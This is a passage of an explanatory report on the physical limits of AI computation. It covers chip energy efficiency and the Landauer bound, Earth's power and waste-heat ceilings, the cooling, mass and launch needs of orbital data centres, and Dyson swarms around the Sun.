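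Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year, which would make them almost four times as efficient over the four years from the H100 to Rubin. Rubin is 3.5 times as efficient as the H100 with 8-bit numbers, but only 1.6 times as efficient with 16-bit numbers. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from using numbers with fewer bits. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

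### The limit of present transistors

Nearly all chips use a type of circuit called CMOS, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it could become. They add the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

**E = N × Q + N × C × L × V²**

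E is the energy per operation and N is the number of transistors that switch, each with one wire to charge. Q is the heat from one transistor switching, C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre holds per volt), L is the wire's length and V is the voltage.

In the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, a 4-bit operation takes 300 switches at 1.7 × 10^-19 J each, or 5 × 10^-17 J for switching. Charging 300 wires, each about 50 nanometres long, at a quarter of a volt takes about the same amount of energy. Together, these allow about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from their ranges and obtained a lower central estimate, 4.7 × 10^15, because a high value for either energy dominates the sum.

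Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so the efficiency limit for 16-bit numbers is one-sixteenth of the limit for 4-bit numbers. The 16-bit limit is 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, and Ho and colleagues put the possible improvement at 50 to 1,000 times. Compared with the efficiency of a whole Rubin site, the central estimate allows a 170-fold improvement with 8-bit numbers and about a 340-fold improvement with 4-bit numbers.

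Wires are a large part of the problem. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but a wire's capacitance per metre hardly changes as the wire shrinks and has stayed about the same since 2007. The estimate leaves out technologies that might avoid this, such as optical links, carbon nanotube wires and chips that compute inside their memory. The estimate is therefore a limit on the present approach, and other kinds of computer could exceed it.

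### Ten erasures per operation

The figure of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule comes from Forethought. At room temperature, one joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one discards 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to ten bits per operation. Dividing 3 × 10^20 by ten gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 4 million times the efficiency of a Rubin site.

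Such an operation would need at least about ten erasures if it discarded its inputs. Real circuits switch far more than ten transistors, and each switch needs well over the minimum energy to prevent errors from random thermal motion. Assuming wires use no energy, the most optimistic transistor figures in the CMOS study give 2.8 × 10^17 operations per joule for 8-bit numbers, a hundredth of Forethought's figure.

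Faster computation also takes more energy. Potapov (2026) points out in the preprint *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* that the Landauer bound assumes infinitely slow operation. An efficiency of 3 × 10^19 is therefore best read as an upper limit that a useful machine would fall well short of. Even at a hundredth of that limit, a machine would be about 40,000 times as efficient as a Rubin site, which is still a larger factor than the room for growth in power.

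### Computing without erasing

Reversible computers could go beyond the Landauer bound because they keep enough information to run every step backwards. Such a machine would calculate an answer, copy it to blank memory, and then run in reverse to undo its intermediate results instead of erasing them. This roughly doubles the number of steps. The machine would eventually have to erase old answers to reuse the memory, but an answer is usually much smaller than the intermediate results that produced it.

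The circuits also have to recover the energy that each switch stores. Ordinary chips discharge their transistors abruptly and lose nearly all of this energy as heat. Adiabatic circuits change the voltage gradually and return most of it to the power supply. Halving their speed roughly halves the energy lost per operation, so four times as many chips running at half speed could do twice as much computing with the same power. Leaking current limits how far designers can slow the chips, but up to that limit more hardware could substitute for more power.

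Ho and colleagues leave adiabatic circuits out of their estimate because designers would have to rework chips substantially to keep the signals in step. In their 2023 talk *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards treat these circuits as a prospect for today's transistor technology. Reversible chips remain experimental, so nobody can yet give a reliable figure for their operations per joule.

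### The computing capacity of a planet

The table multiplies three levels of power by the efficiencies for 8-bit numbers. One of these levels, 6,000 TW, is roughly what solar panels covering all land would produce.

| Power | Rubin site, 7 × 10^12 FLOP/J | Limit of present transistors, 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J | Ten erasures at the Landauer bound, 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 GW | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP/s | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP/s |
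| 600 TW | 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP/s | 7.2 × 10^29 FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10^34 FLOP/s |
| 6,000 TW | 4.2 × 10^28 FLOP/s | 7.2 × 10^30 FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10^35 FLOP/s |

The top left figure is the computing capacity the world's data centres could have if they spent all their power on the newest AI hardware. Their actual capacity is much lower. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the AI chips installed by January 2026 matched about 15 million H100s, which is roughly 3 × 10^22 operations per second with 8-bit numbers.

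Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain. By that measure, 600 TW of Rubin hardware would match about 4 trillion brains, or 500 for each person alive. Hardware at the limit of present transistors would match about 90,000 brains per person with the same power.

The climate effect of the power use in each row depends on the energy source. With nuclear electricity, 600 TW of heat would allow only a third of the computing shown, and solar panels producing 6,000 TW would warm the planet by several degrees.

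### Which limit comes first

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches the 40% in its title. At that rate, chips would use up the remaining 170-fold improvement in energy efficiency in about 15 years. Epoch AI also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year and would extend this to 20 years. Power would take far longer to reach its limit, because even if data centres' electricity use grew by 15% a year, it would take more than 60 years to reach 600 TW.

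If no new technology replaced present transistors, efficiency would therefore stop improving in the 2040s, when computing would still produce only a tiny fraction of the heat that the ceiling allows. If efficiency grows by 40% a year and power by 15%, total computation grows by 61% a year. Without the efficiency gains, it would grow by 15% a year.

The efficiency limit also sets a minimum price for computing, however cheap chips become. At 8 cents per kWh, a dollar buys 45 million joules, enough for about 5 × 10^22 operations with 8-bit numbers at the CMOS limit. A calculation of 10^32 operations would cost about $2 billion in electricity alone.

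### Forethought's orders of magnitude

In March 2025, Forethought estimated how far AI could progress before reaching physical limits. It expressed the estimate in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and considered power, chips and software separately.

For power, it assumes that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. It also assumes that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these assumptions allow a 300,000-fold increase in power for AI chips, which it rounds to five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add about nine more.

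Forethought's figure of a 3,000-fold increase is too high. For primary power, that increase would mean 60,000 TW, half the sunlight Earth absorbs. Solar panels with 20% efficiency covering the whole planet, including the oceans, would produce only about 19,000 TW. Forethought also leaves out the warming from waste heat. If the 60,000 TW came from fusion or fission, the added heat would be at least twice the amount that could trigger a runaway greenhouse effect.

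The five orders of magnitude are more plausible than the assumption behind them, because AI would use only part of this energy. AI's assumed share of electricity is about 4 to 11 GW, and 300,000 times that is 1,100 to 3,300 TW. Solar panels on 20 to 60% of the world's land could supply that much power. If other uses of energy stayed the same, the panels would warm Earth by about 0.7 to 3 K because they would darken the ground.

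A strict 1 K limit on warming from waste heat gives almost the same answer. An increase from the current 4–11 GW to 600 TW is 55,000- to 160,000-fold, again about five orders of magnitude. This requires nearly the whole heat budget to go to computing, whereas in Forethought's calculation, AI uses at most 30% of the electricity.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 GW in late 2025, which leaves room for a 20,000-fold increase (4.3 orders of magnitude) before reaching 600 TW.

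Forethought estimates that chips could become two orders of magnitude more energy-efficient with present technology, and six near the Landauer bound. Its estimate for software is far larger and less certain. It assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, compared with 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning, so matching the brain's learning efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another four to ten, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

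The three kinds of progress add up to 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, and software accounts for more than half of them. Better software does more useful work with the same number of operations, so it adds no heat. The software estimate ranges from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and that uncertainty is larger than the estimate for power. A planet's power budget therefore limits the number of operations much more firmly than it limits what AI could do with them.

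### Whether better efficiency lowers the heat

More efficient computers reduce waste heat only if computing grows more slowly than efficiency. Recently, computing has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while its data centres' power capacity tripled each year. Without better hardware, that growth would have required even more power.

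Epoch AI also finds that chips draw about as many watts per dollar of purchase price as they used to, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at similar rates. If that continues, their total power use will follow total spending on chips, however efficient they become.

These trends do not show that better efficiency causes the extra demand. That effect, which economists call rebound, occurs when efficiency makes something cheaper to use and people use more of it as a result. For AI, energy efficiency alone has a small effect on price because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. By Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100, halving the electricity per operation would cut the combined cost of the chip and its power by about 5%. Cheaper hardware and more useful AI models probably explain much more of the growth in demand.

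FLOP per joule also misses part of the improvement, since memory and the links between chips affect how quickly AI models can run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations. Nvidia claims that its Rubin systems can produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt as the previous generation. That figure is Nvidia's projection for one AI model, and the comparison for its eight-chip server includes the gain from skipping zeros in the calculation for Rubin but not for the older chip.

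Demand may still grow faster than these gains. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a shortage of computing is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that work through long documents and histories.

An operator with a fixed grid connection and unmet demand will use all the electricity available, so doubling efficiency doubles the computing and leaves the heat unchanged. The same would be true of the whole planet if demand for computing were still unmet at the heat ceiling.

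## Whether orbiting computers can be powered and cooled at scale

A satellite has no air or water to carry its heat away, so radiators have to send all of it into space as infrared. It also has to stay in sunlight or carry batteries to keep running. Engineers know how to cool and power satellites, but they disagree about how much the equipment would weigh, and therefore how much computing capacity rockets could put into orbit.

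### How large a radiator has to be

A radiator in orbit is a flat panel with coolant flowing through it. Both faces can radiate, but the panel also absorbs some heat from the Sun and Earth. The area it needs is

**A = P / (2εσT⁴ − q)**

where P is the heat to remove, εσT⁴ is the power that each square metre of one face emits under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, and q is the heat that each square metre of panel absorbs from its surroundings.

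Suppose a radiator has to remove 1 MW of heat at 320 K (47 °C), slightly above the 45 °C limit for water entering Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware. With an emissivity of 0.9, each face emits 535 W per square metre, so each square metre of panel emits 1,070 W from its two faces. By Parrack's geometry, Earth fills about 26% of each face's view when the panel is at 550 km with its edge pointing at the planet. Earth emits 240 W per square metre, so the two faces together absorb about 111 W of its infrared per square metre of panel. If the coating absorbs 10% of sunlight, light reflected from Earth adds at most 21 W. That leaves 938 W of net cooling per square metre, so the radiator needs 1,070 square metres of panel.

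This assumes that the panel's edge also points at the Sun. If one face pointed at the Sun instead, it would absorb another 136 W per square metre, and the panel would need an area of 1,250 square metres. The table shows both results at other temperatures.

| Radiator temperature | Emitted by both faces, per m² | Panel for 1 MW, edge to the Sun | Panel for 1 MW, one face to the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
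| 293 K (20 °C) | 750 W | 1,610 m² | 2,070 m² |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 1,070 W | 1,070 m² | 1,250 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 W | 715 m² | 790 m² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,610 W | 400 m² | 430 m² |
| 700 K (427 °C) | 24,500 W | 41 m² | 41 m² |

A hotter radiator can be much smaller, but heat flows to it from the chips, so the chips have to be even hotter and wear out sooner. A heat pump could keep the radiator hotter than the coolant, but it would need power. If the pump moved heat from coolant at 320 K to a radiator at 350 K using three times the theoretical minimum work, the radiator would be only 14% smaller, and the satellite would need 28% more electricity.

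### What a megawatt of computing weighs

In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates how large a satellite must be to supply its computers with 1 MW. He adds 25% for pumps, radios, steering and power conversion, so the satellite has to generate 1.25 MW of power and shed the same amount of heat.

After allowing for electrical losses, ageing and some battery charging, he finds that the solar panels must deliver 1.69 MW when new. They would cover 5,640 square metres at 300 W per square metre and weigh 16.9 tonnes at 100 W per kilogram. The radiators, running at 350 K, would cover 2,500 square metres and weigh 12.5 tonnes at 5 kg per square metre. The structure, thrusters, communications equipment, shielding and computer housing would add 5 to 30 tonnes, for a total of 34 to 59 tonnes.

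SpaceX's claims for its AI1 satellite imply a mass of only 18 tonnes per megawatt of average computing power. At the best values in Turyshev's ranges for existing technology, 165 W per kilogram for solar panels and 2 kg per square metre for radiators, the panels and radiators would weigh about 15 tonnes per megawatt, leaving 3 tonnes for everything else. SpaceX would therefore have to do better than those ranges or use smaller radiators than Turyshev assumes.

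Turyshev uses 1 MW as a unit for calculation but expects real constellations to use satellites of around 100 kW. He cites growth of 17 to 46 GW for American data centres between 2023 and 2028, which would take 170,000 to 461,000 such satellites to supply. In his example of a modular cluster, each satellite weighs about 4.9 tonnes. A Falcon 9 can lift 22 tonnes to low orbit, or four satellites, so the full number would need roughly 42,500 to 115,000 launches. Universe Today's article on the preprint gives almost 9,000 launches, which does not fit its own figure of four satellites per rocket.

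### Why estimates of cooling differ

Parrack and Moorhouse call radiative cooling "surprisingly manageable", although their radiator is much cooler than Turyshev's. They originally estimated that a panel at 20 °C would shed 633 W per square metre. Denkenberger, the reader who also questioned their cooling costs, found two errors in this estimate. They had assumed that the panel absorbs Earth's infrared as weakly as it absorbs sunlight, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. They had also counted Earth's infrared on only one face.

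Correcting both errors lowers the figure to 522 W. Parrack accepted the first correction and estimated that the lower figure would raise the total cost of orbital computing by only about 1%. He then proposed turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun, which would raise the figure to 650 W at 675 km. Denkenberger doubted that this would help, because the hot solar panels would then radiate heat onto the radiators.

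The table compares these estimates with the others. BCG estimates that a 100 kW satellite needs about 400 square metres of radiator. It also mentions 110-square-metre radiators from SpaceX. The last row is based on the assumption that one of these radiators cools the original AI1 at its 150 kW peak.

| Estimate | Temperature | Faces counted | Heat shed per m² | Radiator for 1 MW of heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
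| Parrack and Moorhouse, original | 293 K | two | 633 W | 1,580 m² |
| Parrack and Moorhouse, corrected | 293 K | two | 522 W | 1,920 m² |
| Turyshev | 350 K | one | 501 W | 2,000 m² |
| BCG | not given | not given | 250 W | 4,000 m² |
| SpaceX, 110 m² for 150 kW | not given | not given | 1,360 W | 730 m² |

Turyshev and the corrected Forethought estimate nearly agree on radiator area only because two differences cancel. His radiator is hotter, which reduces the area needed, but his formula counts only one radiating face, which increases it. He also assumes that other parts of the satellite block some of the radiator's view of space and that each face absorbs 150 W per square metre from its surroundings. If both faces of his panels could radiate, he would need half the panel area. If the panels had to run at 320 K instead of 350 K, his formula would give 4,100 square metres instead of 2,500.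 SpaceX's figure is physically possible, because a 110-square-metre panel could shed 150 kW at about 348 K if both faces had a clear view of space.

A radiator's weight per square metre matters as much as its area. Denkenberger considers a radiator made of a one-millimetre carbon-fibre sheet, which would weigh a little under 2 kg per square metre without pipes. Turyshev's figure of 5 kg per square metre includes coolant channels, supports and protection against punctures.

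The launch price determines whether that weight makes cooling impractical. At $250 per kilogram, launching Turyshev's 12.5 tonnes of radiator would cost about $3 million, compared with $20 million for a megawatt of chips at $20,000 per kilowatt. At today's $1,500 per kilogram, the launch would cost $19 million, about as much as the chips. Cooling is therefore manageable if launch prices fall as far as Parrack and Moorhouse's case for orbit already requires.

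### Large satellites and small ones

Satellite size affects cooling because heat has to travel from the chips to the radiator. Denkenberger estimates that one large station of the kind Parrack and Moorhouse considered would need coolant pipes about a metre across. The pipes would be heavy, and one leak could disable much of the station. Long structures also bend more easily. If a beam's stiffness and weight per metre stay the same, doubling its length cuts its sway frequency to a quarter, which makes the satellite harder to steer.

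Google's plan, Suncatcher, uses many small satellites. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 satellites flying within a radius of 1 km. Laser beams spread as they travel, so fast links are easier between satellites that are close together. If each satellite supplied 100 kW, a gigawatt would take more than 120 such clusters. Links within a cluster would be much faster than links between clusters. This difference would limit the size of a single training run more than the total amount of computing.

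Other designs are larger. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes hanging computers and solar panels along a tether to provide 2 to 20 MW. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a 16 MW satellite that places chips between a layer of solar cells and a radiating sheet. Each chip uses the electricity produced around it and sheds its heat locally, so the satellite needs no separate radiator or long coolant pipes.

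This works because a solar panel already has to radiate nearly all the sunlight it absorbs, so using its electricity to run chips inside the panel hardly changes the amount of heat it must radiate. A panel that absorbs 90% of sunlight and radiates from both faces settles at about 340 K, or 65 °C. The chips would be somewhat hotter, which is warm but not impossible. If engineers can build such a panel, it would remove most of the 12.5 tonnes that Turyshev assigns to radiators.

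### Staying out of Earth's shadow

Turyshev's figure of 34 to 59 tonnes includes no batteries, because he assumes a dawn–dusk orbit with almost no time in shadow. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) makes a similar assumption for single-rack satellites that must each shed 175 to 275 kW of heat. It puts the angle between the Sun and the orbital plane at about 80°, and the satellites stay in sunlight whenever that angle exceeds 65°.

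Because Earth's axis is tilted, the angle in a low dawn–dusk orbit falls to about 59° near one of the solstices. For roughly three months, satellites at 550 km pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit, for up to 21 minutes at a time. Raising them to the 675 km that Parrack suggests would shorten the longest eclipse only to about 19 minutes.

Turyshev estimates in a later preprint that a 1 MW cluster would need 6.46 tonnes of batteries to keep working through a 21-minute eclipse, Universe Today reports. An operator could instead switch the computers off during eclipses and lose about 5% of the year's computing.

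A satellite must orbit at an altitude of about 1,450 km to avoid Earth's shadow altogether, and radiation is stronger there. Turyshev roughly estimates that the five-year radiation dose at 1,200 km is two to four times the dose in a dawn–dusk orbit at 600 km.

Most other low orbits are much worse. According to *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (2026), a satellite in one of them can spend 35 minutes of every orbit in shadow and heat up and cool down about 25,000 times in five years, which ages its batteries and soldered joints. Batteries to power it through a 35-minute eclipse would weigh 4.9 to 9.7 tonnes per megawatt.

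### Nuclear reactors in orbit

A reactor would work in shadow and replace the solar panels, but it would not remove the need for large radiators. At 25% efficiency, it produces three joules of waste heat for every joule of electricity. Because that heat leaves the reactor at about 700 K, shedding 3 MW of it takes only about 120 square metres of radiator. The computers still need their own large radiators because their heat has to leave at 320 K or less. Universe Today reports that the nuclear design reduces the area of these cooler radiators by only 6%.

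Turyshev finds that a compact reactor would save about 10 of the 43 tonnes per megawatt needed for today's solar panels, batteries and radiators. Lighter solar panels could erase that saving, as could extra shielding to protect the chips from the reactor. The reactor would save $190 in launch costs per kilowatt-year if it ran for ten years, but add $783 if it ran for two. The operator also could not let a spent reactor burn up in the atmosphere, and would have to move it to a higher orbit and leave it there.

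### Replacing parts by robot

When a satellite's chips fail or become outdated, an operator could replace the parts instead of discarding the whole satellite, as Turyshev proposes in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

His 1 MW cluster has ten working satellites of 100 kW each and one in reserve. The computers sit in 200 cartridges of 5 kW each, which robots can replace. The robots would make about 400 replacements a year, about 70 for failed or worn-out parts and the rest for planned upgrades. This work would take 560 to 700 robot-hours and 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes of supplies a year.

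To replace a cartridge, the satellite must cut the cartridge's power before a robot disconnects it, because a working cartridge that loses its coolant warms by about 0.4 °C a second and can overheat within a minute. The robot must also wait for the electrical system to discharge, since the stored energy could damage the connector. Turyshev suggests that no more than one replacement in a thousand should need outside help. At 1 GW, even that rate would mean about 400 such replacements a year.

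Servicing does not clearly reduce launch mass. Disposable satellites weighing 49 tonnes per megawatt and lasting five years would require launching 9.8 tonnes per megawatt each year. The serviced cluster weighs about 61 tonnes, including its robots, spare parts and reserve satellite. That is 4.9 tonnes a year over 12.5 years, and supplies add 6.6 tonnes a year in the central case, for a total of 11.5 tonnes a year. Spare hardware for failed chips would make the disposable satellites heavier and narrow the gap. Servicing would still give operators newer chips sooner.

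### Links to the ground

A laser link to the ground carries much less data on average than at its peak, because satellites pass out of view and clouds block the light. Turyshev estimates that a 200-gigabit-per-second link would average about 26 gigabits per second. At that average, a 1 MW satellite running at 80% load could transfer 14.8 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing. A 10 MW satellite with the same link could transfer a tenth as much per kilowatt-hour.

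This limit rules out jobs that constantly move large files to and from Earth, but probably not chatbots. If a text query used 1 watt-hour and exchanged 10 kilobytes, chatbots would need 0.01 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, over a thousand times less than the limit. At that rate, fewer than a thousand such links could serve even a terawatt of computing if the satellites passed data among themselves.

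### What a terawatt would take

One terawatt is 18 times what the world's data centres draw today and about a six-hundredth of the waste heat that would warm Earth by 1 K. The table scales up Turyshev's 100 kW satellites and SpaceX's original AI1, assuming that each Starship flight carries 100 tonnes and that satellites last five years.

| For 1 TW of computing | Turyshev | SpaceX's claims for AI1 |
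|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 10 million | 8.3 million |
| Solar panels | 5,640 km² | not given |
| Radiators | 2,500 km² | about 900 km² |
| Mass | 34–59 million tonnes | 18 million tonnes |
| Starship flights to build the fleet | 340,000–590,000 | 180,000 |
| Flights per day to keep replacing it | 190–320 | 100 |

Turyshev's panels would cover a modest area, less than a twelfth of the roughly 71,000 square kilometres of land that solar farms like those Stern and colleagues measured would need to generate 1 TW. The number of launches is the greater obstacle. Even with SpaceX's lighter satellites, a Starship would have to take off about every 14 minutes just to maintain the fleet.

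Broken satellites would be another problem. Turyshev's target for the 100 kW satellites is a catastrophic failure rate of 1 to 3% a year. At that rate, a fleet of ten million would lose 100,000 to 300,000 a year, and many of these could no longer steer away from others. The fleet would also be crowded, because only a narrow set of orbits follows the line between day and night. With satellites 1 km apart, ten million would fill about 230 rings around Earth.

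If the operators of a terawatt fleet burned up their old satellites, 7 to 12 million tonnes of material a year would enter the upper atmosphere, hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes that meteoroids bring in. Much of it would be metal, and nobody can say with confidence how that amount would affect the ozone layer or the climate. The fleet would probably have to recycle most of its hardware in orbit.

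### How much heat would still reach Earth

Launches would add little heat. One Starship flight burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which releases about 5 × 10^13 J. At the launch rates in Turyshev's column, all flights together would release an average of 0.1 to 0.2 TW. If the methane came from fossil gas, burning it would emit less than 1% as much carbon dioxide as today's fossil emissions.

The satellites' own heat matters more. A dawn–dusk satellite usually circles just outside Earth's disc as seen from the Sun, so its panels collect sunlight that would have missed the planet. A 1 TW fleet with 5,640 square kilometres of panels would absorb about 6.9 TW of sunlight, because the panels turn less than a quarter of it into electricity. All the absorbed energy eventually leaves the satellites as infrared, and from an altitude of 550 km about 26% of that infrared strikes Earth. The table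 gives a rough balance, allowing for the weeks when the satellites pass behind and in front of the planet.

| Effect of a 1 TW dawn–dusk fleet at 550 km | Heat gained by Earth |
|---|---|
| Infrared from solar panels and radiators | +1.7 TW |
| Earth's own infrared, absorbed by satellites and sent back | +0.2 TW |
| Rocket fuel | +0.2 TW |
| Sunlight blocked while satellites pass in front of Earth | −0.3 TW |
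| Total | +1.8 TW |

A gain of 1.8 TW would warm Earth by only about 0.003 K. Per watt of computing, however, this is more than the heat from a data centre on the ground, unless that data centre runs on nuclear power or another source that wastes most of its heat. At this rate, a dawn–dusk fleet at 550 km would warm Earth by 1 K at about 330 TW, compared with 590 TW for computers on the ground. Moving computers to this orbit would therefore avoid the limits of the electricity grid but not the heat ceiling.

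Other orbits would add less heat to Earth. Satellites in a low orbit near the equator spend over a third of their time between Earth and the Sun. A 1 TW fleet there would block about 3 TW of sunlight that Earth would otherwise absorb, roughly cancelling the heat it sent to Earth. Raising a dawn–dusk fleet to 2,000 km would cut the share of its heat that strikes Earth from 26% to 12%. From geostationary orbit, at 35,786 km, the share would be well below 1%, but satellites there would need 10 to 19 tonnes of batteries per megawatt to work through the longest eclipses, and rockets would need more fuel to get them there.

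## Computing with the whole output of the Sun

Computers in orbit around the Sun could use far more sunlight than computers on or near Earth. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 W, 19 trillion times the rate at which the world uses primary energy, and Earth intercepts less than a billionth of it. A Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun, could capture much of the rest. By the formula that Nachtrieb and Smith use, energy use growing at an ordinary rate of 2% a year would take about 1,500 years to reach the Sun's output.

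### From Dyson's search to nested computers

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (Dyson, 1960) as a way to find other civilisations. He expected a technological species to keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy. He calculated that growth of 1% a year would expand industry a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Jupiter's material, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer 2 to 3 metres thick, enough for habitats and machinery.

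A Dyson sphere would have to radiate as much energy as its star produced. Dyson put its temperature at 200 to 300 K, so it would glow in infrared at wavelengths that pass through Earth's atmosphere. Astronomers could look for this glow even if the sphere's builders never sent a signal. Dyson later called the sphere "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

In *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), the futurist Robert Bradbury proposed turning the sphere into a computer made of shells nested around a star like Russian dolls. The innermost shell would run on starlight, and each shell farther out on the waste heat of the one inside it. The outer shells would be colder and need more radiator area. The last would be about as cold as the background radiation of space, according to *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a mailing list message.

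Other futurists had imagined a single computer the size of Jupiter. *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) objected that such a computer could not use all of a star's power without melting, and that pumping coolant through it would waste most of its energy. The Stefan–Boltzmann law supports the objection about melting, because an object of Jupiter's size would need a surface at about 18,000 K, three times as hot as the Sun's, to radiate the Sun's output.

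*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) describes a general trade-off: spreading a computer out makes it easier to cool, but signals take longer to travel between its parts. Gravity also limits the size of a compact computer. Sandberg calculated that a solid diamond sphere would collapse under its own weight if its radius exceeded about 9,760 km, one and a half times Earth's. At 300 K, a sphere of that size could radiate only about a billionth of the Sun's output.

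### What a colder surface gains

A computer that runs on sunlight can use only part of the energy as work, because some has to carry away the entropy that arrived with the light. Colder heat carries more entropy per joule, so a colder outer surface leaves more energy for work. The largest share available is

**η = 1 − T / T_sun**

where T is the temperature of the outer surface and T_sun is that of the Sun's surface, about 5,770 K. A colder surface also lowers the Landauer bound. But the surface still has to radiate the Sun's whole output, so its area grows as 1/T^4.

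Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, combines these effects. Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, treats the swarm as a thin sphere that radiates outwards. For computers at the Landauer bound, he finds

**r = (4/3) × L / (k_B T ln 2) × (1 − T / T_sun)**

where r is the number of bits erased per second and L is the Sun's output. The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy per joule than heat passed to a body at the same temperature. The table applies the formula to two spheres. Distances are in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is Earth's average distance from the Sun.

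| | Surface at 300 K | Surface at 100 K |
|---|---|---|
| Heat radiated per m² | 459 W | 5.7 W |
| Area | 8.3 × 10^23 m² | 6.7 × 10^25 m² |
| Radius | 1.7 AU | 15 AU |
| Share of sunlight available as work | 95% | 98% |
| Landauer bound | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 9.6 × 10^-22 J |
| Bits erased per second | 1.7 × 10^47 | 5.2 × 10^47 |

The colder sphere needs 81 times the area to do about three times as much computing. Nearly all the gain comes from the lower Landauer bound. Computers that used a fixed amount of energy per operation, far above the bound, would do only about 4% more computing, because the colder sphere can extract that much more work from sunlight.

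At ten erasures per operation, the 300 K sphere could perform 1.7 × 10^46 operations per second. That is almost a trillion times as many as equally efficient computers on Earth could perform with 600 TW.

### Nested shells and limited material

Wright finds that nesting shells brings no benefit at the Landauer bound. If a 300 K shell sits inside a 100 K one, the inner shell erases 1.7 × 10^47 bits per second and the outer one 3.5 × 10^47, for a total equal to what the outer shell could erase alone. The total depends only on how much entropy the light gains between the Sun's surface and the outermost shell, so adding an inner shell doesn't change it. With less efficient engines, an inner shell reduces the total. In Wright's model of a practical heat engine, the pair does 22% less computing than the outer shell alone.

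Nested shells do help computers that work far above the Landauer bound, as today's do. Each shell gives off all the energy it receives, and the next can turn part of that heat into work. The 300 K shell extracts work equal to 95% of the Sun's output, and the 100 K shell around it extracts another 67%. Together they could do 64% more computing than a single 100 K shell. Wright calculates that five shells, from 1,000 K down to 10 K, would extract work equal to 3.6 times the Sun's output, but the 10 K shell would need 810,000 times the area of the 300 K shell.

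If builders have too little material to surround the Sun, they should place it close to the Sun. A smaller share of the sunlight can be turned into work there, but the light is stronger by more than enough to compensate. For ideal engines, the best distance is about 1.6 times the Sun's radius, where the collecting surface would be at 4,600 K. No known solid would survive that temperature, so in practice the best distance is the closest the machines can withstand. Silicon chips would have to be much farther out.

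Once a swarm surrounds the Sun, extra material adds little computing. Doubling the mass of a large sphere increases its computing by about 19%. Wright finds little further gain per gram once the swarm uses about 10% of the starlight, so he expects efficient spheres to be small and hot. His limits assume ideal devices that let light through in only one direction, and he warns that real spheres could look quite different.

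### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could build a swarm of solar collectors from Mercury's material. They wanted to show that humanity could send probes to every reachable galaxy, and a complete swarm would supply the energy to send them in about six hours or less. The collectors are thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would provide 3.9 kg per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

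Automated machines would mine Mercury, throw the material into space with electric launchers and make it into collectors. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury, so the machines could mine faster. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive as usable power.
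- A tenth of that power launches material, at about 9 million joules per kilogram. The rest goes to processing and losses.
- Making the collectors and moving them into position takes five years.
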